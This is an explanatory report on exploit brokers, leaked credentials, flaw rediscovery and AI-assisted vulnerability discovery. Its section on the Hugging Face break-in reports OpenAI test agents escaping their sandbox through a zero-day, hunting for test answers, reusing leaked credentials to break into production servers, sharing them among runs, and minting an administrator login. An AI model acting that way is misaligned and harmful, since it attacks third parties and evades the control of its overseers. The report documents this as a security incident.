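The Williams case is a rare one with evidence of both promised and paid prices. His contracts promised about $4 million for eight tools, an average of $500,000 each. He is known to have received about $1.3 million, or some $160,000 per tool. His largest contract, for $2 million, was consistent with a price Operation Zero had advertised three months earlier, so the advertised prices have some basis in real offers. The tools were stolen, however, and some may have been only parts of exploits, so an honest seller with a complete exploit chain might have got more.

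### The thefts from Trenchant

Williams, an Australian, had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's equivalent of the NSA, before joining a company that became part of Trenchant. In April 2022 he opened an email account under the name "John Taylor" and offered Operation Zero an exploit. The first contract was for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. Over the next three years he stole at least eight exploit components from Trenchant's offices in Washington and Sydney.

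Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, but this did little to protect it from Williams, who had permission to use the network. He copied the code onto a portable drive, transferred it to his own computer and removed anything that pointed to him or the company.

At some point Williams learned that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero. He went on to sell at least one more tool. Then, in October 2024, the FBI told Trenchant that some of its tools had reached a foreign broker. The company opened an investigation and had the person running it report to Williams, who became general manager that month. A subordinate lost his job over the leak and later said he had been a scapegoat.

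Williams knew the FBI was investigating when he signed a $500,000 contract in June 2025. He met with agents days later. In August they confronted him with the evidence, and he confessed. He pleaded guilty that October, and on February 24, 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* notes that prosecutors haven't accused Trenchant or L3Harris of wrongdoing.

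The theft cost Trenchant more than it earned Williams. He told the FBI that two of the tools alone might represent a $35 million loss, and prosecutors asked the court to make him repay that sum. Zero Day reports that the court set the total at $11.3 million. His lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products rather than classified ones, that the broker had private customers as well as governments, and that Williams had chosen the tools he thought least likely to cause harm. That last argument is hard to accept because he kept selling after his code had turned up with another broker.

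On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. It said the firm had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026). The Treasury didn't name that user, but it also sanctioned a suspected member of Trickbot, a ransomware gang that has attacked hospitals, for helping Zelenyuk. This suggests the broker had contacts in organised crime, though it doesn't prove that Trickbot received any of the eight tools.

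### From spies to thieves

A leak of state hacking tools nine years earlier did far more damage. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools stolen from the NSA in 2016, and in April 2017 it released EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows. Microsoft had published a fix a month before, but many machines didn't have it. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments as a result.

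The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry. The attackers collected about $140,000 in ransoms, a tiny sum compared with the damage they did. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were.

Coruna is a kit of 23 exploits, arranged in five chains, for attacking iPhones that visit a web page. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces three users during 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company was using it against chosen targets. By summer, suspected Russian spies had put it on hacked Ukrainian websites to attack selected visitors. At the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it on a large set of fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency from anyone who visited with a vulnerable iPhone.

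Google doesn't know how the kit passed between these groups, but suspects a market in "second hand" exploits. Such a market would make economic sense, because the kit may be worth more to a thief than to its first owner. Apple fixed the newest browser flaw in the kit in January 2024, so by 2025 Coruna worked only on phones whose software was more than a year out of date. That makes it unreliable for a spy who needs to reach one particular diplomat, but a thief who attacks every visitor to a website can still make money from those with outdated phones.

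The kit's origin is only partly known. Kaspersky's *Coruna* compares the kit's code with the exploits from Operation Triangulation, the campaign against the company's own iPhones. One Coruna exploit is an updated version of a Triangulation exploit, and four others share its underlying code. Two of those four date from after Kaspersky exposed the campaign. A Kaspersky researcher concludes that the original developers kept working on the code. The shared code is strong evidence of a common source, but Kaspersky doesn't identify the developers.

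The case for a US origin is weaker. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes a founder of the phone security company iVerify, who thinks the code very likely came from the US government because it resembles other tools linked to the government. The same post cites two anonymous former L3Harris employees who told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. They knew the company's iPhone tools, so their account deserves some weight.

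The court records don't identify what Williams stole, and no public evidence shows that it included Coruna. The dates are compatible with him having sold Coruna, since he was selling exploits when somebody was writing its newest parts.

A second kit, DarkSword, has spread in a similar way while attacking much newer phones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) found it in use from November 2025 against people in Saudi Arabia, and then in Turkey and Malaysia by customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company. The suspected Russian group that had used Coruna in Ukraine began using DarkSword there too. The group behind the Saudi attacks made basic mistakes, such as sending some phones an exploit meant for a different version of iOS, so an attacker evidently doesn't need much skill to obtain a very sophisticated exploit.

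Criminals have since put both kits behind online ads. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) link an operation to more than 480 ad domains between May 12 and November 17, 2026, with targets in over 47 countries. Tapping one of its ads on a vulnerable iPhone loads a page that can steal passwords, photos and the recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets, without any further action by the user.

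MoldyRoost's operators run it like a sales business. Their software checks each visitor's iOS version, picks one of up to four kits, and records which ad campaign brought in each stolen wallet. Leaked code refers to an exploit for iOS 26.3, which came out in 2026, but the exploit file was missing, so the leak doesn't prove that the operators could break into phones running that version. The domain and country counts measure how widely the operators advertised, not how many people they robbed.

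These kits have reached other people through websites they had reason to trust. In a separate attack on November 16, hijacked programs on the sites of 178 organisations stole payment card details and served Coruna and DarkSword to iPhones. *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that attackers have been using leaked kits against employees' phones, which may hold work passwords as well as personal ones.

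The developers of Coruna, which was used in the mass iPhone hacking reported in 2026, apparently finished it around the end of 2023, when language models were nowhere near able to write such exploits. Google noticed comments in the criminals' own malware that looked as if a language model had written them, so AI may have helped with the last and easiest part. Most of the harm from Coruna still belongs in the pre-AI baseline, even though much of it happened after capable AI arrived.

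### Half-days

If AI can find the flaws that brokers sell, an exploit may lose value before anyone fixes the flaw. In her essay for Margin Research, d'Antoine calls such an exploit a "half-day". It is technically still a zero-day, but AI models are searching the software it attacks so heavily that buyers have to assume someone else will find the flaw soon.

Suppose an exploit is worth $50,000 to a spy agency for each month it works. If the agency expects it to last two years, it should pay up to $1.2 million. If AI cuts the expected life to six months, the exploit is worth $300,000. The RAND study found an average life of almost seven years, so lifetimes could shrink a lot from that level.

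A half-day may also be worth less than its buyer expected because a rival already has it or the buyer's own AI finds the same flaw the next day. A researcher who used another company's model to find the flaw may have revealed it to that company. Exploits for equipment that few people examine could keep their value or even gain some, and d'Antoine expects the market to swing quickly between too many exploits and too few.

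Margin Research is a small security firm that works in this market, and d'Antoine calls the offensive trade "our industry". She therefore knows how buyers behave, but her firm has a commercial interest in persuading them that they need expert advice. Her basic argument doesn't depend on trusting her, though, because anything that makes rediscovery more likely shortens the useful life of a secret flaw.

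Cheaper exploits wouldn't necessarily make people safer. A thief who plans to attack a million phones over a weekend doesn't need an exploit that will still work in six months. If spy agencies stop paying high prices for short-lived exploits, more of those exploits may end up with thieves.

### Have prices moved?

There is better evidence that flaws have become cheaper to find than that exploits have become cheaper to buy. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery. Xint, which sells AI tools for finding flaws, reports in *The falling cost of a hack* that the cheapest successful search for one serious Chrome flaw cost $43 in July and about $4 in September. A flaw still has to be turned into a working exploit, but researchers have also used a public model to build a complete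 Chrome exploit chain in six days, which the headline of The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) values at $250,000.

None of these figures is a price that a government or a broker paid. Advertised prices rose steeply between 2019 and 2025, probably in part because phones became harder to attack. But an advertised price can stay the same for years while the prices in real deals change. Such changes are even harder to see when payment is made in stages. Under Williams's last contract, a patch soon after delivery could have reduced what the seller received from $500,000 to $300,000 without changing the agreed price.

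Supply also fluctuated before AI could have been responsible. In May 2020 Zerodium stopped buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for two or three months because too many people were offering them. So a price cut in 2026 wouldn't by itself show that AI had increased supply. Price cuts would be stronger evidence if they mainly affected exploits for browsers and other software that AI models search heavily for bugs, while prices for exploits in obscure systems stayed steady.

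Exploits seem to be getting less scarce, whatever has happened to their prices. Proofpoint's *Once in a BlueMoon* (2026) describes several state-aligned groups rapidly adopting the same chain of Chrome and Windows zero-days. The groups could have done this without AI, by sharing the chain or buying it from the same supplier.

### Sanctions and the Pall Mall Process

The February 2026 sanctions freeze any US property belonging to Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and five associates, and generally forbid Americans to do business with them. One of the five is Advance Security Solutions, the broker that advertised $20 million for a way into any smartphone. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* notes that the sanctions were the first use of a US law against the theft of trade secrets by foreigners. They will probably deter researchers who sell under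 their own names. They would have done less to stop Williams, who was already breaking the law under a false name and taking payment in cryptocurrency.

Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to limit the misuse of commercial hacking tools. Its main product is a voluntary code of practice for governments, published in April 2025 and initially backed by more than twenty countries. Israel, where NSO and Candiru are based, wasn't among the first supporters. The code gives governments a common standard for buying and overseeing such tools, but there is little public evidence that it has reduced the trade. Earlier US measures also had mixed results. The US put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021, but NSO's customers were still infecting phones in Serbia in 2026.

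Rules for brokers also can't stop criminals from using Coruna, a kit they have already copied. iPhone owners can block it by installing an update that Apple released in January 2024, but many of those still at risk have gone nearly three years without doing so.

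## What can attackers do with billions of leaked passwords?

A credential is anything a computer accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, a login cookie or a secret key that one program uses to access another. An attacker with a working credential may not need an exploit, because he can log in as its owner.

### How credentials leak

The largest collections come from breached databases. Every site with user accounts keeps some record of its users' passwords, and a thief who copies that record may get millions at once. Phishing pages collect passwords from people who type them into a fake login form. Infostealers copy everything a browser has saved, including the address of the site for each password. According to heise online's *Have I Been Pwned*, some victims install an infostealer along with a supposed crack for popular software. Programmers also accidentally publish keys in code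 that anyone can read. GitGuardian, a company that searches for such keys, counted about 24 million new ones in public code on GitHub in 2024.

A careful site stores only a hash of each password, the result of a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. At each login, it hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. Thieves who steal the hashes have to guess passwords one at a time, hashing each guess, such as "123456", and looking for accounts with the same hash. Sites can slow them down by adding a salt, a different piece of random text for each user, before hashing. Two people with the same password then have different hashes, so thieves have to attack each account separately.

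For *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?* (2017), Thomas, Li and colleagues tried about 3.4 billion guesses on leaked hashes and recovered 35.8% of the passwords. They ended up with 86% of the passwords from the LinkedIn leak in readable form, but none from Dropbox, because that leak didn't include the salts Dropbox had used. With the salts, a thief could still have guessed the weakest Dropbox passwords one account at a time.

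Leaked passwords are useful on other sites because people reuse them. Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a free service that tells people whether their details have leaked. His *2 Billion Email Addresses Were Exposed* gives the example of passwords leaked from a forum for commenting on cats, which might also open the same people's shopping and email accounts. In credential stuffing, criminals use software to try huge lists of leaked logins on sites like these.

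A second login step, such as a code from a phone, stops most credential stuffing, but it doesn't stop someone who has stolen a login cookie. After a successful login, the site gives the browser a cookie so that it doesn't have to ask for the password and code again on every page. If an infostealer copies the cookie, the attacker can load it into their own browser and use the victim's account until the cookie expires. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that attackers get around standard defences with stolen cookies and with long-lived tokens, which let one online service act for a user on another.

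### Sixteen billion passwords

In June 2025, news sites reported that 16 billion passwords had leaked, or about two for every person alive. Cybernews, which broke the story, had added up 30 collections that partly overlapped. Hunt complains in *That 16 Billion Password Story* that outdoing the previous headline has become a kind of sport. He later obtained 2.7 billion of the records and found only 109 million different email addresses, so each address appeared about 25 times on average.

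Much of the data in new collections is also old. In October 2025, Have I Been Pwned added 183 million email addresses from infostealer logs gathered by Synthient, a security firm. The site already had about 91% of them, and just over 16 million were new, according to Hunt's *Weekly Update 475*. The next month it added 2 billion addresses from credential-stuffing lists, which combine passwords from earlier breaches, according to the site's *Synthient Credential Stuffing Threat Data Breach*. Of the 1.3 billion different passwords in these lists, 625 million were new to the site, but some of those could have leaked years before anyone sent them to Hunt.

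A better measure is how many stolen passwords still work. Thomas and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared passwords stolen in different ways with the victims' current Google passwords in 2016 and 2017:

| How the password leaked | Victims whose current Google password it was | Likelihood of hijacking, compared with a random Google user |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of another site | 7% | 10 times |
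| Keylogger (malware that records typing) | 12% | About 40 times |
| Phishing | 25% | 400 times |

Phishing victims fared so much worse partly because 83% of the phishing kits also recorded the victim's location. Google treats a login from an unusual place as suspicious even if the password is right, but a thief who knows the victim's location can imitate a normal login.

Google (2017) reported that 12% of the breach records paired a Gmail address with a password, and that 7% of those passwords were valid. So fewer than one record in a hundred contained a working Google login. Across 3.3 billion records, that would be about 28 million logins, or somewhat fewer if some were repeats.

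These figures are nearly ten years old, and newer studies mostly don't measure how often a thief's attempt succeeds. For example, the internet company Cloudflare found that in late 2024, 41% of successful logins to sites it protects used a password that had already leaked. This suggests that reuse is still very common, but many of those logins were presumably people getting into their own accounts.

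### The Snowflake thefts

Snowflake is a US company that stores and analyses data for large businesses. In 2024, criminals stole data from many of its customers by logging in with the customers' passwords, which infostealers had copied, in one case as early as November 2020. The criminals did not break into Snowflake itself. Snowflake and Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, warned roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected. The criminals stole records of the calls and texts of nearly all AT&T's mobile customers from six months of 2022. They also stole data from Ticketmaster and the bank Santander.

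The accounts the thieves entered had no second login step, and their passwords hadn't been changed since the infections. Some of the infected machines belonged to contractors, who also used them for games and pirated software. Mandiant found that about 80% of the accounts the thieves used had credentials already known to have leaked, so many victims could have found out themselves that they were at risk.

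Headline totals mislead, but old data can still do great harm. The thieves probably didn't need much skill to find the valuable logins, since infostealer logs list the site each password is for, and a simple text search would pick out Snowflake's. The need for money mules limits theft from bank accounts, but these thieves didn't need any because they demanded that the companies pay them not to publish the data.

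One host or supplier often holds many companies' data. In an annual study by the telecoms company Verizon, the share of breaches involving a third party doubled to 30%, and the study pointed to reused credentials at such hosts and suppliers (Security Management, *Verizon 2025 DBIR*, 2025). A year later, the share was 48%.

### Stolen logins or software flaws?

Two large annual reports estimate how break-ins begin. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) uses data supplied by about a hundred organisations, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the company's own investigations.

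| Source and period | Began with stolen credentials | Began with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon, year to October 2024 | 22% | 20% |
| Verizon, year to October 2025 | 13% | 31% |
| Mandiant, 2024 | 16% | 33% |
| Mandiant, 2025 | 9% | 32% |

Both reports show stolen credentials falling, but only Verizon's shows exploits rising. Part of the fall in Verizon's figure for stolen credentials is because it began to count pretexting separately. In pretexting, an attacker invents a story to talk someone into helping, often by phone. Under the old method, the figure would have been 16%.

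Mandiant's cases point to a similar shift. Voice phishing rose to 11% of intrusions, and callers often try to get a password or have a help desk reset one. The attacker still ends up with a working login, but the case counts as voice phishing rather than stolen credentials.

Attackers also use stolen logins after the initial break-in. Verizon found credential abuse at some stage of 39% of breaches, more than any other method it compared. Security Management's *Verizon DBIR* (2024) gives nearly 38% for the 2024 edition, so the share may have changed little, if the two figures are comparable. Stolen logins matter more in the cloud, where attackers often have less software to exploit. SecurityWeek reports that 16% of the cloud intrusions Mandiant investigated began with stolen credentials and 6% with exploits.

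### Are there too many to work through?

Credential-stuffing software can test leaked logins without anyone reading them. The main thing that slows it down is that sites block large numbers of login attempts. So even before AI, there was reason to doubt the assumption that most leaked passwords are safe because nobody has time to go through them.

Criminals also divide the work, with access brokers finding ways into companies and selling them to ransomware groups. Verizon found that the typical asking price was about $700 for an ordinary user's account and about $1,300 for an administrator's. At those prices, working company logins can't be very scarce. Some groups now skip the sale. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that the median time between one group's break-in and a second group gaining access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, apparently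 because the groups arrange the handover in advance.

It is harder to say how many ransomware attacks begin with a leak, because many victims would have had a recent leak by coincidence. In Verizon's data, 73% of victims had leaked credentials within the previous year, and half of those had a leak in the 95 days before the criminals named them publicly. But the median small organisation in the data had seven leaks a year, or one about every 52 days.

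AI could make more difference with material that takes judgement to use. A stolen mailbox might contain a password in an attachment to an unrelated email, and a key in a configuration file might give access to a test system or to the payroll system. As an invented example, a thief who has files from 10,000 infected computers and needs five minutes to assess each would need about 830 hours. A language model that cost two cents per computer could do the same work for $200.

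There is some evidence that criminals have tried this. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a Russian-speaking criminal had used its Claude model to turn infostealer logs into profiles of the victims. Mandiant describes QUIETVAULT, an infostealer that checked infected machines for AI tools and used them to search for configuration files. Neither report shows how much more the criminals stole than they would have with ordinary search software.

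The evidence on matching identities is stronger, though it comes from a research test. In 2026, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues used language models to link anonymous online accounts to named people. In one test, the models found up to 68% of the matches and were right 90% of the time, while the best older method found almost none. A thief could use this technique to learn that the owner of a leaked gaming password runs a company's servers. But leaked logins usually include an email address, which often identifies the owner without any AI.

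### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models used leaked credentials in a real break-in that nobody had asked for. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to test how well the models could find and exploit flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) says that the models had no direct internet access but got online through a zero-day in the software that supplied them with packages. They then guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test.

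According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent (a model working through a long task by itself) found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset on July 10. It confirmed that the accounts could change things on the site, then posted the credentials on a message board that the agents had improvised, where agents in other test runs could find them. Over the next three days, agents used exposed credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of its production servers, collect more credentials and download four private code repositories.

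Hugging Face noticed the attack before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an AI system carrying out many thousands of actions over a weekend. The company found that the attacker had reached some internal datasets and several credentials but had not tampered with public models. Its account begins with a malicious dataset and doesn't mention the 14 users, whose part in the attack OpenAI later reported. OpenAI connected the two cases on July 20, after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learning that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

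The models also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services. They relayed traffic through one, stored data in another, and only looked around in the other two. In a separate test on July 19, another OpenAI model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator login for itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

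This is strong evidence that AI can use credentials it finds. With nobody directing them, the agents found credentials, worked out what they gave access to and passed them on. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions against Hugging Face failed, but the rest were enough to get in.

The incident is weaker evidence that AI can work through billions of passwords. The agents needed only a handful, and they found 14 of them in one place. The users' logins weren't enough to get into Hugging Face's servers, and the agents also had to exploit software flaws. OpenAI paid for all the computing, while a criminal would have to weigh that cost against the likely takings.

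Hugging Face used AI for much the same sorting. In hours rather than the usual days, its models went through more than 17,000 recorded events and listed the credentials the attacker had touched. That speed helps defenders a lot, because a stolen key stops working once its owner cancels it. The company ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines because safeguards on the first commercial models it tried couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the attack data.

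### Making a leaked password useless

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of matched keys. The private key stays on the user's devices or in a password manager, and the site stores only the public one. At login, the device uses the private key to answer a fresh challenge from the site. A thief who steals the site's database gets only public keys, which can't be used to log in there or on other sites. A phishing page gets nothing useful either, because the passkey works only with the genuine site's address. If everyone used only passkeys, attackers would gain very little from AI that could sort every leaked password.

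But most sites that accept passkeys still accept passwords, or let people who lose a device recover the account by email or phone. An attacker can go after the weakest of these methods. Passkeys also don't protect the cookie that the site issues after login. Sites can make cookies expire sooner, which annoys users, or tie each cookie to one device so that a copy won't work elsewhere. Google has been developing a version of the second method for Chrome since 2024.

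A second login step protects less well than a passkey, but it would have stopped the Snowflake thieves from logging in with passwords alone. Snowflake made it the default for users in new customer accounts from October 2024. But Verizon found that only 23% of the outside suppliers it studied had completely fixed missing or badly configured second steps on their cloud accounts. Fixing half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months.

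Keys that programs use are harder to protect this way, because a program can't check a phone or scan a fingerprint. Attackers used stolen keys of this kind to take over software packages in the Shai-Hulud attacks. Companies can issue keys that expire within an hour and give access to only one resource, which makes a key found in old logs useless, but many companies still don't do this. GitGuardian found that 70% of the working keys it had spotted in public code in 2022 were still active more than two years later.

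## How long does a hidden flaw stay hidden?

An attacker who expects a flaw to stay secret for years can save the exploit for the right target, but one who expects only weeks of secrecy has to use it soon or sell it for less. Defenders need secrecy too, but for a shorter time. When a researcher reports a flaw, the people fixing it often ask for an embargo, an agreement to say nothing in public until a fix is ready, because an earlier announcement would reveal the flaw to every attacker before users could patch it.

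Governments want both to exploit software flaws and to get them fixed. US spy agencies use flaws to break into foreign computers, but American hospitals and banks run much of the same software. Officials use a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep a flaw secret or report it. Secrecy adds little risk for Americans if rivals rarely find the same flaws, but if rivals often do, it leaves Americans open to attacks that somebody else may already be able to carry out.

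### A private stockpile

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) draws on the records of BUSBY (a pseudonym), a private group that develops exploits, many of them for governments. The records cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, and more than half of the flaws were still publicly unknown when the data ended.

On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years after someone at BUSBY found the flaw. A quarter lasted no more than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart checked whether characteristics such as the type of flaw or public source code predicted a long life. They found no statistically significant predictor, though their sample may have been too small to reveal one.

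According to Ablon's slides on the study, the two researchers estimated rediscovery by counting, at the end of each year, the flaws in the stockpile that other people had found and made public. They then removed those flaws and carried the rest forward. In the median year, 5.7% had become public. When they checked every 90 days instead, the median was 0.87%, and over the whole 14 years the figure was 40%.

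If flaws became public at a steady 5.7% a year, they would stay hidden for about 17 years on average, not 6.9. But the yearly figures varied a lot, and flaws that became public often did so in their first year. A stockpile full of older flaws that are still hidden therefore makes a new exploit seem less likely to become public than it is.

BUSBY could also replace what it lost fairly quickly. Once its researchers had an exploitable flaw, they needed a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. They finished 71% of exploits within a month, but the slowest took 955 days.

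All of this data comes from one group, which withheld another 20 to 30 exploits as too sensitive to share. The study also measures how often flaws became public, while a government mostly wants to know how often its adversaries find them. Ablon and Bogart had no data on adversaries, so they assumed public researchers were a reasonable substitute, and they call this a "weak assumption".

The study's figures could be too high or too low. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, notes that rival spy agencies may search very different software, in which case the study overstates their overlap. But the figures leave out any spy who finds BUSBY's flaw and keeps quiet. They also leave out theft, which is how the NSA and Trenchant lost their tools.

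### A higher estimate

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 reported flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. At least two parties had independently found 12.7% of them. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. Earlier estimates of the overall share had ranged from 1% to 9%.

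Counting duplicates was difficult. The first version of the paper counted some duplicates that Google's own testing software had generated and some repeat reports from the same person. Herr, Ablon and colleagues presented another count in which Chrome's rate was only 6.2%.

Still, the two studies probably disagree mainly because they examined different kinds of flaws, rather than because of bad counting. Herr and his co-authors studied flaws that someone had already reported, in four heavily examined products. Many people who search those products want a reward or public credit, and they may use similar tools. BUSBY's researchers covered 64 software makers, wanted flaws that would stay secret, and may have used different techniques. Their records also include flaws that nobody else found, which can't appear in a collection of public reports.

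The two percentages also cover different lengths of time. The 5.7% is for a year, while the 12.7% has no fixed period. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about three years before two teams found it within days of each other.

### Sparse or dense?

Security people call a program's flaws sparse if there are few of them and dense if there are many. If a program has six flaws, fixing one removes a sixth of them, and an attacker who relied on that flaw may struggle to find another. If it has 6,000, fixing one hardly changes anything, although the attacker loses the work that went into the exploit, about three weeks at BUSBY's median speed.

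Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, describe a way to estimate the total that the security researcher Dan Geer borrowed from biologists who count frogs. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in a program and a second team finds 50, of which 10 were also on the first team's list. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about a quarter of all the flaws, which makes 200 in total:

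total ≈ (40 × 50) / 10 = 200

If the lists had only one flaw in common, the estimate would be 2,000. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Some real flaws are easier to find than others, and when both teams find the easy ones, the estimate comes out too low.

The low overlap between BUSBY's flaws and publicly known ones could mean that flaws are dense, so two searchers rarely find the same one, or that they are very hard to find. Ablon and Bogart point out that either explanation supports keeping a stockpile. If flaws are dense, reporting one protects people only a little, and if they are hard to find, a rival probably won't find the same one. The opposing view is that even a small chance of a rival finding a flaw is too great a risk if the damage could be severe.

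Aggarwal and Singh think AI has shown that flaws are dense. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 searched the code of Firefox, which experts had been examining for decades. In two weeks it produced 112 reports, and Mozilla, Firefox's maker, confirmed 22 of them as vulnerabilities. Fourteen were high-severity, nearly a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

This is good evidence that people had missed many flaws, but it doesn't show how many are left. To find out, someone would have to search again just as hard and see whether they find fewer. Aggarwal and Singh give figures for such a test, but the figures are hypothetical. They also work for HackerOne, a bug-bounty company that sells help with managing flaws.

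The number of flaws that matter also depends on who is attacking, so usable flaws might be sparse for one attacker but dense for another. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice, while Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits from the same set of flaws.

### Duplicate reports in 2026

In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who helps handle security reports for the cloud software OpenStack, started a discussion titled *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* on a public mailing list. He was tempted to assume that anyone could find a flaw that a language model had found, and to stop keeping such flaws secret.

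Other developers had noticed the same problem. Clemens Lang (2026) of Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while the flaws were still under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) said that Linux kernel developers were getting duplicate reports within the few days it takes to accept a fix. Douglas Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs were reported more than once.

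Dirty Frag was a pair of flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of most Linux machines. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat date one of them to January 2017 in *Dirty Frag*. It had been in Linux for more than nine years when a researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, reported it on April 30, 2026. Another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, independently reported it nine hours later.

The timing may be less of a coincidence than it looks, because a similar Linux flaw called Copy Fail had just become public and may have led many people to search the same kind of code. No public evidence shows that either researcher needed AI to find Dirty Frag. Human experts can find the same flaw at nearly the same time without it, as they did with Heartbleed.

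It would be wrong to conclude from these cases that rediscovery has risen from 5.7% to a third. The numbers measure different things:

| Source | Flaws counted | What counted as rediscovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | One group's secret exploits, 2002–2016 | Someone else made the flaw public | 5.7% in the median year |
| Herr and colleagues | Reported flaws in four products | A second party disclosed the same flaw | 12.7% overall |
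| Bagnall | Valid reports to Samba | More than one report arrived | Perhaps a third, with no stated period |

Bagnall's figure is the most comparable to the 12.7%, and the gap between them is large enough to take seriously. But his figure is one developer's rough impression of one project. It may also reflect how many more people are now searching, and it covers flaws that today's models can find, which may be easier to find than the ones a spy agency keeps. A better test would be to take a stockpile built before 2025 and check how many of its flaws AI tools have found since, but nobody has published such a test.

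By Geer's method, frequent duplicate discoveries suggest that the pool of flaws is small, so developers might be able to fix most of what current models can find. But people using similar models will tend to find the same flaws even if many others exist, and a better model may find flaws that current models miss.

### HAWK

A security system can also have a weakness in its mathematics, even if the code has no mistakes. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signatures in use today. It became a candidate for a US government standard and survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

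Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview then found an attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, it cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which would remove much of its appeal. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

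Earlier researchers had proved that a certain symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but didn't know whether anyone could. Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One dismissed the crucial idea too early, and another worked out how to use it. The person supervising them wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly advised them on organising the work.

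Nobody was using HAWK to protect real data, so the attack put no one at risk. Serious flaws have been discovered late before. In an earlier round of the same standards effort, researchers found a way to break a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop. The model made much less progress against AES, an encryption standard that experts have studied intensively for about 25 years. It sped up the best attack on a weakened version by 200 to 800 times, but that attack is still completely impractical, and the full cipher is unaffected.

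So long, intense public review still seems to be strong evidence against hidden flaws. Two years of review is weaker evidence than it used to be, at least if nobody has also used a strong AI model to look for flaws. Many programs and lesser-known ciphers have never had even that much review.

### Should reports stay secret until a fix is ready?

The open-source developer Willy Tarreau thinks embargoes now make people less safe, because users stay exposed to anyone else who finds the same problem while the developers wait. He proposes releasing fixes quickly and leaving unnecessary details out of the public notes. Renaud Allard (2026) replied that embargoes had always been a poor idea. Alan Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle wrote that the Linux kernel and three projects that run the internet's address system seem to share Stanley's doubts about embargoes.

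Unannounced security fixes cause trouble for the companies and volunteers who package software for others. In an exchange Kroah-Hartman quoted, Yves-Alexis Perez complained that packagers can't study every change to every project, so they miss security fixes nobody points out.

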